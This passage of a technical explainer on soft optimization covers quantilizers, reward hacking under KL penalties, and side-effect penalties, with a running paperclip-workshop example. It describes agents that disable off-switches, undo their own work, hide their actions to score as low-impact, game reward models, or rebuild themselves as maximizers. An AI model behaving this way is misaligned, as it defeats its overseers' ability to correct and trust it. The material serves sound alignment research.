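The limit also indirectly caps the expected number of clips. The number of clips can't be negative, so the same inequality applies to clips as to harm, and a q-quantilizer's expected output is at most 1/q times the operators' average. But that average depends on what the operators do and how many clips that produces. If a raid yielded a million clips, the operators would average about 10,000 even though they raid only one time in a hundred. A 0.1-quantilizer would average about 100,000, though it would be no more likely to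 raid the neighbor than before.

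## What sets a quantilizer's fraction and base distribution

A quantilizer's designer has to supply the fraction q and the record of ordinary behavior. If she tries several values of q and keeps the one whose results she likes, she is doing what the designer with the penalty weight of 10 did. But she can instead calculate q from how much harm the workshop is willing to accept.

### A budget for harm

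Let c be the average harm per order when the operators do the work, and let C be the most harm per order, on average, that the owners will tolerate from the agent. A q-quantilizer's expected harm is at most c/q, so it stays within the budget if c/q ≤ C, or

q ≥ c/C

Lowering q gets at least as many clips, so the designer should choose the smallest value allowed, which is c/C. The operators cause 1 unit of harm per order. If the owners will tolerate 5 units, q is 0.2, and if they will tolerate 20, q is 0.05. If they will tolerate only half a unit, c/C is 2. Since q can't exceed 1, no quantilizer can guarantee to keep the harm within that limit.

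The owners can find c in their yearly bill for damage. They might get C from an insurance policy or from what the neighbor has agreed to put up with. They can know both numbers before the agent acts, so q can help explain its behavior without circularity. But q is still partly stipulated, through the choice of C. An owner who settles on a tolerance of 5 units because a 0.2-quantilizer seems about right is deriving C from q instead of q from C.

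Gillen (2023), in *soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, thinks a harm budget is a poor way to choose q, because designers don't know how much harm the agent's actions do or how much is too much. Even the average is hard to estimate when the harm is rare. Suppose one order in 10,000 ends in a fire that does 10,000 units of harm. Fires then add 1 unit to c, but there is a 90 percent chance that owners who watch 1,000 orders will never see one. If they saw no other damage either, they would estimate c at zero, and any q would then satisfy the formula, however small. A participant in the discussion of Alex Appel's *infrafunctions and robust optimization* raises a similar worry, that someone has to run the base behavior many times, including its most dangerous parts, to learn how safe it is.

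### Habits the agent inherits

Much of the agent's restraint comes from the operators. If they never raided the neighbor, no quantilizer would either. If they raided him half the time, they would cause an average of 50 units of harm per order, so a budget of 5 would rule out every quantilizer.

The rule therefore explains why a 0.1-quantilizer raids the neighbor no more than ten times as often as the operators do, but not why the operators do it only one time in a hundred. That depends on their consciences, the local police and their relations with the neighbor. Much of the explanation therefore lies outside the rule, though it isn't circular, because the operators' habits are on record before the agent starts work.

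The designer also has to choose whose behavior goes into the base distribution. Suppose the day shift never raids the neighbor and the night shift does so on one order in 50. If the shifts handle equal numbers of orders, the pooled record has one raid per 100 orders. An agent based on the day shift alone would never raid, whatever its q.

MIRI gives the example of an AI system that is told to cure cancer and might lower cancer rates by spreading another fatal disease. A quantilizer is less likely to do this if its base distribution gives the plan a low probability, so whoever defines that distribution decides which shortcuts to make unlikely.

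A base distribution can also be too modest. In the version of quantilizing that Arbital describes, the agent compares its plans with what would happen if it did nothing. If a good future is very unlikely then, the agent would aim for something worse. For agents based on human behavior, Gillen suggests that a 0.001-quantilizer is about as intelligent as the most intelligent person in 1,000, though he warns readers not to rely on this estimate. That might be enough to run a workshop, but not to do something that no human has come close to doing.

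### When no fraction works

Stuart Armstrong has described how a quantilizer fails if q is too large, because the agent settles for mediocre plans, or too small, because only plans that exploit flaws in the proxy remain. In the workshop, the agent fills the order only 37 percent of the time at q = 1 and always raids the neighbor at q = 0.01.

A good q exists only if some fairly common plans score well and do little harm. Suppose the workshop's machines are broken, so the only way to make clips is to take the neighbor's machines. Every plan that scores well is then harmful, and changing q can't fix that.

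Armstrong also considered accepting any plan whose score is within some percentage of the best score. This is dangerous when the score is the number of clips, because only the raid comes within 20 percent of 1,000. It works better with a capped utility and an easy task. Armstrong suggests asking for a single paperclip and leaving suitable equipment available, so that people can see in advance that a safe plan would very probably succeed.

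In the workshop, we could score plans by their chance of filling the order. With a margin of 10 percent, the normal run is acceptable because its score of 0.90 is within 10 percent of the raid's 0.999. An agent that picks acceptable plans in proportion to how often the operators use them then raids one time in 40. With a margin of 5 percent, the normal run is not acceptable, and the agent raids one time in ten. The designer still has to choose the margin, but she can check whether it includes a plan she knows is safe.

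### Choosing q from the quality of the measure

Gillen prefers to derive the fraction q from evidence of the proxy's reliability. In a simple version, which he credits to Jessica Taylor's proof, the designers know the average gap between an action's proxy score and its true value when people behave as usual.

Suppose the owners review the operators' past orders and find that the clip count overstates an order's worth by 20 clips on average. A quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely as the operators to choose any given order, so the clip count overstates the worth of its orders by at most 20/q clips on average. Its orders are therefore worth, on average, at least its expected clip count minus 20/q.

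| q | Expected clips | Largest average overstatement | Worst-case value |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 74.8 | 20 | 54.8 |
| 0.8 | 93.5 | 25 | 68.5 |
| 0.4 | 127 | 50 | 77 |
| 0.2 | 154 | 100 | 54 |
| 0.1 | 208 | 200 | 8 |

The best fraction, q, is 0.4, at which the agent copies what the operators do when they choose a normal run or better. If the average overstatement were 10 clips, the best q would be 0.1, and if it were 30, the best q would be 0.8. The less reliable the measure, the more closely the agent should imitate the operators. The calculation weighs harms and benefits on the same scale, so nobody had to decide how much harm was too much.

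In Gillen's own version, the agent has a probability distribution over the true value of each plan instead of a single score. Designers test it on examples that people have rated and that played no part in its training. They record a loss for each example, which is large if the agent had considered the true value unlikely. Suppose they can guarantee that the average loss on ordinary behavior is at most B, and let K be a constant large enough that loss + K is never negative. Under a rule that makes no plan more than 1/q times as likely, the average loss L then satisfies

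L + K ≤ (B + K)/q

The agent considers every utility function that fits this limit and chooses the mixture of plans with the best worst case, which determines q. In Gillen's toy examples, the result is sometimes a quantilizer and sometimes a rule that also avoids the highest-scoring plans because their estimates are too noisy.

A guarantee of this kind can be much too pessimistic. Gillen cites a guarantee that a program for reading handwritten digits has an error rate below about 16 percent, when the estimated true rate is 1.8 percent. If the workshop's owners had to inflate their figure of 20 clips by the same factor, they would get about 178, and the best q would be 1, which means the agent would just imitate the operators.

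One commenter objects that almost any sensible way of restraining an agent is optimal under some assumption about what could go wrong, so deriving a rule from an assumption does little to justify the rule unless the assumption matches what we know. Gillen agrees, but argues that his assumption is meaningful and that designers can measure the number it depends on.

Appel's article shows that the rule with the best worst case depends on how designers have measured the proxy's error. If they know the average size of the errors on ordinary behavior, that rule is a quantilizer. If they know the root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight, the rule raises each plan's probability in proportion to how far its score exceeds a cutoff. If they know a maximum size for the error on anything the operators do, the rule is to take the highest-scoring of the operators' plans.

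With a root-mean-square error of 101 clips, for example, the workshop's cutoff is 50 and the agent raids the neighbor 27 percent of the time, while a 0.4-quantilizer does so 2.5 percent of the time. The difference comes from how much the raid might be overrated. Because raids are so rare, an average error of 20 clips allows an error of 2,000 on the raid, while a root-mean-square error of 101 allows only about 1,010.

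Another commenter expects people will always be tempted to lower q a little further, because each small step seems harmless. Gillen concedes this but hopes people will be less inclined to adjust a calculated number than one picked by hand.

### When people do good by accident

The harm budget accounts only for harms that the designers overlooked, but operators may also do good that nobody measures, such as resting the machines.

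Carey extended Taylor's theorems to cover hidden benefits as well as hidden harms. In each case, we know a limit on the average hidden harm of the operators' behavior and want the best worst-case result.

| Hidden effects of any one plan | Rule with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Benefits are limited, harms aren't | Quantilizing |
| Harms are limited, benefits aren't | Maximizing or imitating |
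| Neither is limited | Imitating |

In the first case, suppose no plan has a hidden benefit of more than b, and the operators' average hidden cost is at most k. A quantilizer's expected hidden cost is then at most

k/q + b(1 − q)/q

When resting the machines had a hidden benefit of 5, k was zero, and the original formula wrongly gave zero as the upper limit on a 0.1-quantilizer's cost. The actual cost was 10, well below the corrected limit of 45.

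Maximizing can be safe if harms have a limit. Suppose the owners know that no plan can do more than 100 clips' worth of hidden harm. The raid is then worth at least 900 clips, even if they don't know what they forgot. A quantilizer has a worse guarantee, because an adversary could give an enormous hidden benefit to a plan that it rarely uses. The adversary could then make all the other plans as harmful as the limit allows without raising the operators' average harm.

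If benefits and harms are both unlimited, the adversary can attach huge benefits to plans that the agent uses less often than the operators do, and huge harms to plans that it uses more often. Only an agent that behaves exactly like the operators is protected. This may be the most realistic case for broad tasks, since ordinary decisions can have large good or bad effects that nobody foresees. Quantilizing seems better suited to narrow jobs in which people are unlikely to do much good by accident.

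Carey also published an early test of quantilizers in 2019, using three simulated environments that each had a proxy an agent could exploit. People supplied demonstrations by playing, and the quantilizers learned to copy only the demonstrations that scored highest on the proxy.

| Environment | Demonstrations | Proxy | What the optimizer did |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill and never finished |
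| Hopper | 3,835 | Leaning forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

Judged by what the designer really wanted, the quantilizers did better than the optimizers in all three environments. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q at 0.01 also clearly beat imitating all the demonstrations, but those with larger fractions hardly improved on imitation. In the other two environments, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore too strong, since imitation was one of the baselines.

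The results also didn't follow the theory. Only Video Pinball had a limit on hidden benefits, so it was the only environment where quantilizers had a guarantee, yet they did best in Hopper. The number of demonstrations may have mattered, because the top 1 percent is about 38 demonstrations in Hopper but only four in Video Pinball, which is very little to learn from.

### A hundred decisions in a row

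Choosing separately on each of two days made the neighbor's ruin 100 times as likely. In general, an agent that quantilizes n decisions separately can make a sequence of actions up to (1/q)ⁿ times as likely as it was for the operators, or up to 10¹⁰⁰ times for 100 decisions at q = 0.1.

The agent can reach this figure without doing anything strange on any particular day. The operators choose overtime or the raid one day in ten, whereas a 0.1-quantilizer always chooses one of the two. The probability that the operators would do so for 100 days running is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, but the agent is certain to. Suppose the machines can stand a day of overtime but catch fire after a month of it without a break. No operator has ever caused such a fire, so the bill for damage doesn't include one.

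The designer can avoid this by having the agent quantilize once over whole 100-day plans. No plan is then more than ten times as likely as it would be under the operators. But the agent would make only about 95 clips a day, compared with 75 for the operators and 208 for an agent that quantilized separately each day. It would raid the neighbor about three times in the 100 days instead of ten. With longer plans, the daily gain would be even smaller, because good and bad days average out and the best tenth of the operators' plans is hardly better than the rest.

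Gillen suggests choosing a plan one step at a time, with the probabilities at each step depending on the steps before it, so that the complete plan has the right distribution. The agent could then react to events along the way. He expects the result to look like quantilizing each step separately if the steps contribute to the harm independently, and like quantilizing over the whole plan if the harm depends on how the steps combine. One commenter doubts that this removes the problem, since it may rarely be possible to break a plan down exactly.

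Language models choose one word at a time, so quantilizing each choice would compound the increase in probability over every paragraph. If a model quantilized each word of a 100-word answer with q at 0.1, the whole answer could become 10¹⁰⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution. Best-of-n avoids this by ranking complete answers.

### Would a quantilizer become a maximizer?

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues on Arbital that a quantilizer, unlike a satisficer, "isn't just as happy to rewrite itself as a maximizer" or to build one. The tenfold limit on a 0.1-quantilizer supports this if the operators rarely build maximizers. But the agent holds back only because building a maximizer is rare in its base distribution. If we asked it which rule would produce more clips, it would have to answer that a maximizer would make 1,000 and a 0.1-quantilizer would make 208.

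Gillen admits that quantilizers aren't always reflectively stable, and that one might turn itself into a maximizer or build one as its successor. His best guess at a remedy is to also penalize plans that gain much more power than he would expect a quantilizer to have.

Appel explains why the problem affects any agent that randomizes. If an agent values two options differently, it can always raise its expected utility by dropping the worse one. An agent that can rewrite itself therefore has a reason to remove its own randomness.

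Appel gets around this by changing what the agent believes about its measure. Suppose the agent thinks someone has corrupted the measure in a way it can never repair, and knows only that the average error on the operators' behavior is at most 20 clips. It judges each rule by its worst case. A maximizer that always raids the neighbor could be overrating its plan by 20/0.01 = 2,000 clips, so its worst-case value is 1,000 − 2,000 = −1,000. The 0.4-quantilizer's worst-case value is 77, so the agent prefers quantilizing to maximizing by the same measure it uses to choose plans.

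Appel also proves that such an agent can revise its goal as events unfold without ever expecting, from its starting point, to do better by switching to a different one. The drawback is that the right revision depends on what the agent would have done in situations that never arose.

This supports Yudkowsky's claim better than the ordinary quantilizer does, but only if the limit of 20 clips is correct. A commenter on Appel's article argues that the limit hides most of the difficulty. For the limit to hold, plans to build a destructive maximizer must be rare in the base distribution. But if that distribution comes from a simple model of possible plans, "create an optimizer" may account for most of the highest-scoring plans, and the limit would be false.

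A base distribution drawn from records of human behavior might leave out rewriting an AI system's program from the inside, since people can't do that. But the records could still include building a new program to do the job, and an agent that copied this would have replaced itself without rewriting anything.

### Evidence from language models

Developers have no established way to train a quantilizer yet, and a reply to a reader on Forethought's newsletter calls this an open problem. But they have plenty of experience with related rules that keep a language model close to its ordinary behavior while raising its reward model score. The usual failure is reward hacking, in which the score rises without the answers getting better.

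A common safeguard is a penalty for KL divergence from the original model. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed that its effectiveness depends on how often the reward model makes extreme errors. If these errors are rare enough (a light-tailed distribution), loosening the penalty can make answers arbitrarily good. When they are more common (a heavy-tailed distribution), a model can get an arbitrarily high reward with answers no better than the original model's.

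This can happen because KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small even when a rare answer becomes far more likely. Suppose the original model would give some worthless answer with probability 10⁻²⁰, and the reward model overrates that answer by a million points. Training the model to give it one time in 100 raises the average reward by about 10,000 points. The KL divergence is only about 0.4, while a 0.1-quantilizer's can be as high as 2.3. But a 0.1-quantilizer can make each answer at most ten times as likely, so it would give this one with probability at most 10⁻¹⁹.

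Kwa and colleagues measured existing reward models and found errors consistent with a light-tailed distribution. Their warning about heavy-tailed errors therefore applies to future rewards, and doesn't show that KL penalties were already failing for this reason in 2024.

Huang and colleagues found a limit that applies to every method of choosing among a language model's answers. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the model's ordinary answers. Let M be the average factor by which an ideal chooser would have to raise the probability of the answers it gives. For values of M of at least 16, any method can fall short of the ideal chooser by

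¼ × ε × √M

If the reward model is typically off by 0.1, the shortfall can be 0.1 when M is 16 and 0.5 when good answers are so rare that M is 400. No choice of q or n avoids this, so a better result requires a more accurate reward model or a language model that gives good answers more often to begin with.

Best-of-n can come close to the limit if n is well chosen and the ideal chooser doesn't have to raise any single answer's probability too much. Its performance gets worse beyond a certain n, as it did on the school math problems.

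Huang and colleagues propose an alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, which penalizes large increases in an answer's probability. Its ideal form raises each answer's probability in proportion to how far the answer's score exceeds a cutoff, as Appel's rule does for a known root-mean-square error. In the math tests, its accuracy didn't fall as the number of samples grew, because past a certain point more samples didn't lead it to choose higher-scoring answers.

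Developers who use InferenceTimePessimism still have to set the strength of its penalty, which determines where it stops optimizing. Huang and colleagues report that the method isn't very sensitive to the exact value. This makes the penalty easier to set than n, the number of samples, because drawing too many samples can undo the improvement.

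## Penalties for side effects

A quantilizer mostly leaves the neighbor alone because people rarely rob him. An impact penalty doesn't need a record of what people do, only a baseline to compare the world with:

score = R(s) − λ × d(s, b)

Here, s is the state of the world that the agent brings about, b is the baseline, and R(s) is the reward for the task. The function d measures the distance between s and b, and the weight λ (lambda) is the number of points subtracted for each unit of distance. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, use this formula to compare most of the proposals in the field, which differ in their baseline, distance measure and weight.

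Describing a task is much easier than listing everything the agent should leave alone while doing it. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) calls the second requirement "do nothing else." An impact penalty uses the size of the change an agent makes as a rough stand-in for harm. The reasoning is that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a large change is likely to make things worse.

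### The price of a unit of impact

In the workshop, the reward is the expected number of clips and the distance is the plan's impact, so the best plan depends on the weight.

| Weight λ | Highest-scoring plan | Expected clips | Impact |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Below 4.5 | Raid | 1,000 | 200 |
| 4.5 to 6.7 | Overtime | 120 | 5 |
| 6.7 to 40 | Normal run | 100 | 2 |
| 40 to 60 | Slow run | 60 | 1 |
| Above 60 | Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

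The weight is the number of clips deducted for each unit of impact. Moving from the slow run to the normal run adds 40 clips and one unit of impact, so it raises the net score at any weight below 40. Overtime adds 20 more clips and three more units, so it raises the score only at weights below about 6.7. The raid adds 880 clips and 195 units to overtime's totals, so it raises the score only at weights below 880/195, or about 4.5.

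The agent therefore stops at the normal run because going further would add more penalty than reward, much as a house seller stops waiting for offers when waiting would cost more than it brings in. The agent makes 90 percent fewer clips than it could have, but it still maximizes its penalized score. One difference is that the designer invents the agent's penalty, whereas the seller's costs exist whether or not anyone wants her to be moderate.

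The normal run scores best over a wide range of weights because it yields 50 clips per unit of impact and the raid yields only 5. Whether harmful plans yield so little per unit of impact depends on the baseline and the distance measure.

### Changed from what?

The simplest baseline is the starting state, but using it also penalizes the agent for changes that the agent didn't cause. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested this baseline in a simulated sushi restaurant on a small grid. A conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry customer, and the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square elsewhere. It can get there just as quickly without touching the dish.

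Krakovna and colleagues scored the agent's behavior from 0 (undesired) to 1 (desired), and the agent couldn't see this score. Without a penalty, it scored 0.8. With the starting state as the baseline, and either of the two distance measures that performed best elsewhere, it scored 0. It took the sushi off the belt before a customer could eat it, because the penalty counted his eating it as an irreversible change. A workshop agent with this baseline would have a reason to stop the neighbor from moving away.

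The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But it may have a reason to undo its own work. In another test, a vase is about to fall off the end of a conveyor belt, and the agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent rescued the vase, earned the points and then put the vase back on the belt to break. The vase is broken in the inaction baseline, so the agent lost points for as long as the vase stayed intact. The agent without a penalty scored 0.98 on this test.

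In the workshop, an agent that gets its reward when the hundredth clip leaves the machine could then melt the clips back into wire, which researchers call "offsetting." If that lowered its impact from 2 to 0.5 and the penalty weight were 10, the agent would gain 15 points.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced a third baseline, stepwise inaction, to prevent this. At each step, the agent compares its action with doing nothing for that step only. It loses points once, when it moves the vase, and can't regain them by putting the vase back. With this baseline, every distance measure that Krakovna and colleagues tried did well on both the sushi and vase tests.

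A comparison over a single step can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a moving belt, the vase is still intact a moment later, and by the time it breaks, the new baseline already includes the breakage. The usual remedy is to simulate two futures in which the agent does nothing further, one after the action and one without it, and compare them.

That remedy creates another problem, which Lindner and colleagues illustrate with an agent that goes shopping. The agent opens the front door, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The simulation includes the broken vase, so the agent is penalized as soon as it opens the door, and closing the door afterward doesn't reduce the penalty. The stepwise baseline therefore removes the agent's reason to shut the door as well as its reason to put the rescued vase back on the belt.

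All the inaction baselines also assume that doing nothing is safe, but an agent driving on a highway would crash if it did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent on a winding road could spill coffee all over the car without a penalty, because the default outcome at every moment is a crash that would wreck the car anyway.

### Measuring the distance

Several measures of side effects depend on what the agent could still do after acting. If a designer only counted how many things differ from the baseline, pushing a crate across the floor would count the same as wedging it in a corner where nobody can get it out.

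Let γ (gamma) be a number between 0 and 1 that discounts delay, and let N be the number of steps it takes to get from state x to state y. The reachability of y from x is the expected value of γᴺ when the agent heads for y as effectively as it can. It is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. The simplest measure is then the unreachability of the baseline:

d(s, b) = 1 − reach(s, b)

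The weakness of the unreachability penalty is that every irreversible change gets the maximum penalty of 1, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues showed this with a box that blocks the agent's way. The agent can take the shortest route, which leaves the box permanently stuck in a corner, or a slightly longer one, which leaves it movable. The agent can't restore the exact starting state after either push, so both get the same penalty, and the agent took the shorter route under every baseline.

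They proposed relative reachability instead, which averages the loss of access over all possible states:

d(s, b) = (1/n) × Σ max(reach(b, x) − reach(s, x), 0)

The sum runs over all n states x. Suppose a room has three vases that the agent can break but not mend, and ignore delay by setting γ to 1. The room then has eight possible states. Breaking one vase makes four of these states unreachable, for a distance of 4/8 = 0.5, and breaking all three makes seven unreachable, for a distance of 7/8 = 0.875. With this measure, the agent in the box test behaved almost perfectly.

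One limitation is that the penalty shrinks with each vase the agent breaks, from 0.5 for the first to 0.25 for the second and 0.125 for the third. An agent that has already broken two therefore has much less reason to spare the last. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people value, but somebody would have to specify which states those are.

Attainable utility preservation, the method in *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with goals. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward that the agent could expect from goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the score is

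R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Suppose the workshop's auxiliary goals are making staples and painting signs. If the agent waits, it could later make 80 staples or 20 signs. If it seizes the neighbor's machines, it could make 400 staples or 100 signs, so the penalty before weighting is (320 + 80)/100 = 4, even though nobody mentioned the neighbor. A normal run wears the machines slightly and leaves the agent able to make 78 staples or 19 signs, for a penalty of only 0.03.

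The vertical bars mean that gains count as well as losses. If only losses counted, the raid's penalty would be zero, because the raid leaves the agent better able to pursue both goals. Turner and colleagues counted gains partly because an agent that expects its operators to switch it off can pursue almost any goal better by disabling the switch, and a measure that ignores gains wouldn't penalize that. In a test with an off-switch and the inaction baseline, Krakovna and colleagues found that agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while those penalized for any change left it alone. But penalizing gains also discourages the agent from making improvements.

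### The world without the machine

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, started from a more ambitious comparison. They wanted a very powerful AI to leave the world roughly as it would have been if nobody had turned the AI on. Its utility is

U = u − μR

where u is the score for its task, R is the penalty and μ (mu) is the weight. To make the comparison well defined, they imagine the "on" signal passing through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI can then compare the probable future if the signal got through with the probable future if it didn't.

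They want u to have an upper limit, so that no prize is large enough to justify an enormous impact. In the workshop example, u has such a limit if it is the chance of filling the order. The agent then chooses the normal run at any weight between about 0.017 and 0.45, and that range would be the same if the raid produced a billion clips. But if u is the number of clips, a large enough haul makes the raid worthwhile at any weight.

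One of their measures of impact uses millions or billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. A powerful AI could hardly take over the world without disturbing some of them. For each combination of facts v, the AI compares its probability with and without the signal, and R is the largest difference:

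R = max |P(v | on) − P(v | off)|

Suppose the only fact is whether the neighbor's workshop will be open next week. The probability that it will be open is 0.99 if the AI is off and 0.01 if the AI is on and raids him, so R is 0.98. But this formula becomes less sensitive as the designers add facts that nobody can predict. If they add ten coin flips, the probability that the workshop will be open is spread over 1,024 combinations, and R falls to about 0.001 for the same raid. Half the sum of the absolute differences over all combinations would be 0.98 in both cases. Armstrong and Levinstein offer the maximum only as one possibility and mention that softer versions might work.

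Under another of their measures, an AI has low impact if a well-informed observer many years later would need a lot of evidence to tell whether anyone had turned it on. Someone who lived in nineteenth-century London and left no trace probably had little impact in this sense.

An AI that nobody can detect isn't much use, so the proposal also needs ways to allow the effects people want. One way is to exempt the AI's message from the penalty, but the message could still be dangerous. Another is to split a task between two AIs, such as aiming a laser at an asteroid. One calculates the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical, and each is designed to consider only worlds where the other is switched off. The laser misses in those worlds, so giving the right coordinate has almost no impact there. Both AIs are actually on, so the laser hits. The scheme fails if either AI can detect that the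 other is running.

### From puzzles to a living grid

Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation on five small grids. The main agent planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its surroundings. It had 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals and a penalty weight of 0.67. It had no information about what counted as a side effect.

| What the agent should avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
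|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Bumping into a person | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Disabling an off-switch | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Blocking a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Passed | Passed |

The comparison overstates the newer measure's advantage, because the version of relative reachability in the table used the inaction baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests with the baseline and the way of counting changes that they chose for their own measure. More surprisingly, the newer measure worked with random goals, and five were enough in the crate test. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that actions that damage the agent's ability to pursue one goal also tend to damage its ability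 to pursue many others, including the one its designers had in mind. A version that learned by trial and error instead of planning ahead failed the off-switch test.

In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley introduced a harder test, set in a version of Conway's Game of Life, where cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbors and small disturbances can spread. The agent earns points for creating or removing cells of certain colors. Green cells don't affect its reward, and its side-effect score measures how much it disturbs them. Wainwright and Eckersley wrote that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments.

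Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested a side-effect penalty called attainable utility preservation with a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network generated from random exploration. They compared the agent with one trained by the same method without the penalty.

| Task | Reward | Side effects, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---:|
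| Build patterns | Higher | 28% |
| Remove patterns | About the same | About 75% |
| Build among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build while new cells appear at random | 11% higher | 39% |

An agent with a simpler penalty, for any cell that differed from its starting value, caused fewer side effects in the second and third tasks but earned less reward. In the last task, where the grid changes by itself, this agent usually earned nothing and wandered erratically.

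These results were encouraging for 2020, but Turner and colleagues evaluated the agents on the same grids they had trained on. They also couldn't explain why one auxiliary goal worked better than four or eight, when the small grids had led them to expect the opposite. The penalized agent learned some tasks faster, so the penalty may have guided its learning as well as restrained its behavior.

### Harmless changes and tiny ones

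The method treats change as a sign of harm, and Lindner and colleagues give an example where this fails. An AI runs a chemical plant and receives a penalty based on the mass of waste it releases. One reaction gives off ten tons of oxygen, and another makes the same product but gives off two tons of poison gas. If the penalty's weight is low enough to keep the plant running, the AI chooses the reaction that releases poison. Raising the weight further only makes it close the plant. The penalty would also discourage the AI from removing carbon dioxide from the air as a by-product.

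One reply is that attainable utility preservation can use auxiliary goals that reflect what people value, such as breathable air. Lindner and colleagues accept this, but point out that the designer then has to write down those values for every situation, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

A second objection concerns chaotic systems such as the weather, where moving a hand today can change where it rains next month. Every action therefore has an enormous impact compared with doing nothing. The agent does nothing unless the penalty's weight is very small, and then it is hardly penalized for real damage either. Better predictions make this worse, because an agent that foresees more of its consequences is penalized for more of them.

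Armstrong and Levinstein address this by comparing probabilities instead of particular futures. In their example, an AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast. He votes for Alice partly because of the apricots, and she wins narrowly. If nobody could have predicted this, the apricots didn't make her victory any more likely beforehand, so the AI receives no penalty. Lindner and colleagues thought this approach promising, but knew of no working version in 2021.

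The agent may also do strange things to reduce its impact slightly, as Arbital warns. At a penalty weight of 10, lowering the impact of a normal run from 2 to 1.9 is worth as much as making another clip. If the agent can do this by deleting the wire supplier's records, so that fewer people ever learn of the run, it will. When the penalty is for being detectable, the agent scores higher by hiding what it did. A better baseline alone wouldn't prevent this.

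One proposed remedy for offsetting is to keep rewarding the agent for as long as the vase is safe. Lindner and colleagues reply that the agent would then have a reason to avoid being switched off, since it would lose those rewards. They prefer to use a causal diagram of the task to determine which effects the agent may undo. The vase's survival is a consequence of the task, so the agent should not undo it, but the open door is only a means to the shopping, so the agent may close it. This works when the task has a clear end, and they leave other tasks as an open problem.

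### What fixes the weight

The usual way to set λ is to try several values. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty and kept the one with the best performance score. That was reasonable for comparing penalties, but the score was based on the designers' true preferences, which the agent couldn't see. Anyone choosing λ this way must therefore already be able to tell good behavior from bad.

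Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. If the designer stops at 30 because the normal run looks acceptable to her, λ reflects her judgment of what is enough.

Lowering the weight step by step can also be dangerous. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the AI might do nothing for a million steps and then become dangerous at the next one. This happens in the workshop if the agent finds a discreet way to take the machines, with a measured impact of 16 instead of 200. It then does nothing at any weight above 62.5 and raids the neighbor at any weight below it. No weight produces a normal run, so smaller steps wouldn't help.

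A firm limit on impact would avoid the jump. If the agent may choose any plan with an impact of 2 or less, it chooses the normal run whether the raid's impact is 16 or 200. Lindner and colleagues point out that λ can be understood as standing in for such a limit. It is then the penalty per unit of impact at which an agent free to exceed the limit would choose to stay within it. With the original table, any λ between 6.7 and 40 stands in for a limit of 2, but with the discreet raid no λ does. Either way, the designer now has to decide how much impact is too much instead of what λ should be.

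The right λ also depends on the units of reward. If the designer gives ten points per clip instead of one, she must multiply λ by ten to get the same behavior. Dividing the penalty by the agent's total ability to pursue its auxiliary goals, as in the attainable utility formula, makes λ easier to interpret. In the small grids, reaching the goal earned 1 point and ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. The penalty for reaching the goal was therefore exactly λ, and the agent never went there when λ was above 1. This gives designers an upper limit for λ, but they still have to choose a value below it.

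An independent estimate of harm might supply a value for λ without anyone having to watch the agent. Turner and colleagues say that λ loosely expresses how far the designer believes the reward might be wrong, which suggests a way to calculate it. The workshop's operators cause 1 unit of harm per order on average, and their average impact is 3.45, so each unit of impact comes with about 0.29 units of harm. If the owners would give up 30 clips to avoid a unit of harm, λ should be about 0.29 × 30 = 8.7. At that value, the agent chooses the normal run.

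But the calculation spreads the harm evenly over all impact, although the raids cause all of it. If the owners would give up only 15 clips to avoid each unit of harm, the calculation gives a weight of about 4.3, and the agent raids the neighbor. The raid gains 1,000 clips but does damage that the owners value at 1,500 clips. Setting the weight from an average rate of harm is safe only if the worst plans do no more harm per unit of impact than ordinary ones.

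Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, let experience set the weight. The user chooses a target α for the average loss, where a loss is a number from 0 (no harm) to 1. After each action, the system updates the weight:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

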